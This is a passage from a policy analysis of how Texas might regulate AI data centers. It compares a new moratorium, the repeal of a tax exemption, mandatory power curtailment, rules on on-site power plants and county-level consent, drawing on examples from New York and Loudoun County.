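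Senator Charles Perry, also a Republican, has filed a bill to protect water supplies and communities from the effects of data centers, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026). Some new law looks likely, since senators of both parties support the tax repeal and a Republican is sponsoring the water bill. But a Republican Senate is much less likely to support union labor, so a moratorium that ends only when lawmakers pass Hinojosa's whole list could last a long time.

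### Another halt

The main reason for a new halt is the rush for approvals over the past few weeks. If lawmakers are about to change the rules, developers have a strong incentive to get approvals first, and those approvals will last for decades. A halt would also keep developers cooperative. They answered ERCOT's survey while waiting for grid connections, and they may negotiate more willingly over water and noise if a halt makes them wait for permits.

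The halt would cost more than last time because of its length and the size of the industry. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN estimate that Texas is due to host a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States. A halt that covers everyone also does the most harm to developers with finished buildings, as the connection pause did.

In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a narrower, one-year moratorium that applies statewide but only to new hyperscale data centers. Abbott's permit freeze covered data centers of every size and had no fixed end. Hinojosa's proposal would also cover every size and have no fixed end, and lifting it would depend on a Democratic House and a Republican Senate agreeing on a law.

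Hinojosa could keep most of the freeze's benefit and do less harm by copying New York's limits. She could stop new air permits for large gas plants, let data centers connect to the grid if they pass the eligibility check, and set an end date of September 1. The end date would let developers plan around the halt and give lawmakers a deadline.

### Higher charges

Unlike a halt, higher charges can stay in place indefinitely without stopping anyone willing to pay them. The PUCT can also finish its minimum transmission charge without waiting for the Legislature or the new governor.

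The tax exemption is worth much more to developers than the connection fee that the PUCT dropped in September. If half the cost of a $24 billion, 750 MW project goes on equipment that would otherwise be taxable, the exemption saves the developer $750 million at a 6.25% tax rate. A fee of $50,000 per megawatt would have cost it $37.5 million. Lawmakers who want developers to pay more would raise much more money by passing Huffman's bill than by restoring the fee.

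The usual objection, that developers will build somewhere else, is weaker than it was in 2015, because lawmakers in more than a dozen states besides New York considered limits on data centers this year. But President Trump has said he will work with states that want the projects, and some states may still compete for them.

A more serious problem is that money doesn't solve every complaint. The proceeds of the repeal would go into the state budget, so lawmakers would have to decide separately whether to spend any of the money on water supplies or on the places where data centers are built. A rich company can also pay almost any charge without changing how it operates. Households may be content with the payment, but it doesn't help a neighbor who objects to the noise.

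### Compulsory curtailment

Texas could let data centers connect on condition that they use less power when the grid is under strain. Senate Bill 6 already requires new large loads to do this in an emergency. A stricter law could require cuts on any day when ERCOT expects supply to be tight.

The 65 GW of likely new load could raise a peak like July's to about 156 GW. If each new site had to halve its draw during peak hours, the peak would be closer to 124 GW, and Texas could avoid building many plants and lines that it would need for only a few hours a year.

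The cost to data centers looks bearable. BloombergNEF's estimate of AI revenue comes to about $2.4 million per gigawatt per hour. A 1 GW site that shut down completely for 50 hours a year would lose about $120 million, or 0.6% of its annual revenue. It would lose less if it could postpone some work, such as model training, until the evening, though chatbot users expect immediate answers.

Many operators would avoid even that loss by switching to diesel generators. This would still relieve the grid, but it would expose people living nearby to exhaust on the hottest afternoons of the year, when smog tends to be worst. A curtailment law would therefore need limits on backup generators, or credit for batteries. Lawmakers would also have to let ERCOT give orders to data centers directly, as the PUCT has asked, because relaying orders through a utility takes time.

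Curtailment does very little to address concerns about water and land use, and it doesn't supply power on the many evenings when demand is high but short of an emergency. It is a good way to fit more data centers onto the grid, but some opponents don't want more data centers.

### On-site power

A data center with its own power plant doesn't need to wait for Batch Zero and leaves grid capacity for other customers. Developers have already chosen this option on a large scale. The 24 GW of permitted plants would cover more than a third of the 65 GW of likely new load if developers built them all, though some will serve data centers that never joined ERCOT's queue.

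The drawback is pollution, including greenhouse gases from the largest gas projects. The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026) reported that regulators have also let data centers start up hundreds of smaller sources with no public notice or environmental review.

On-site power also makes a campus depend on one plant and one permit, as the Nexus project shows. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to run whatever turbines it can get, including mobile ones meant for temporary use.

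Lawmakers could keep the benefit to the grid and reduce the harm by making TCEQ judge a campus by its full planned power supply from the start. A developer could no longer begin with a small permit and apply for the rest after construction starts. This would slow the first permit, but the developer, its lender and its neighbors would know what the finished site would be allowed to emit.

### Local consent

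Texas counties have little power over data centers planned outside cities. *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026) reports that local officials in Hood County said they could not stop any of eight planned projects. Giving counties a vote would address complaints that charges and curtailment do not, such as those about noise, traffic and the loss of farmland.

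Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centers, offers one model. In March 2025 its supervisors ended the rule that let developers build data centers on suitable land without the supervisors' approval. New proposals would instead need a public hearing and a vote. Unlike New York's moratorium, the change had no end date, because it altered how the county makes decisions rather than suspending them.

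The risk for developers is that local consent could amount to a ban. In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centers. All but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, ended in favor of restrictions or against development, according to a Ballotpedia count reported by Mesa. Those results exaggerate the hostility elsewhere, because opponents tend to force votes where they expect to win. But in a Gallup survey in March, seven in 10 Americans opposed an AI data center in their area.

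A county is also a poor judge of effects beyond its borders. It might approve a data center for the tax revenue even if the center would draw down an aquifer the next county relies on, or refuse one that would have lowered transmission bills across Texas. Lawmakers could divide the decision, giving counties authority over location, setbacks and noise while the state kept control of water, air and the grid. A developer would then need county and state approval, much as it already needs city and state approval to build in a city with zoning.
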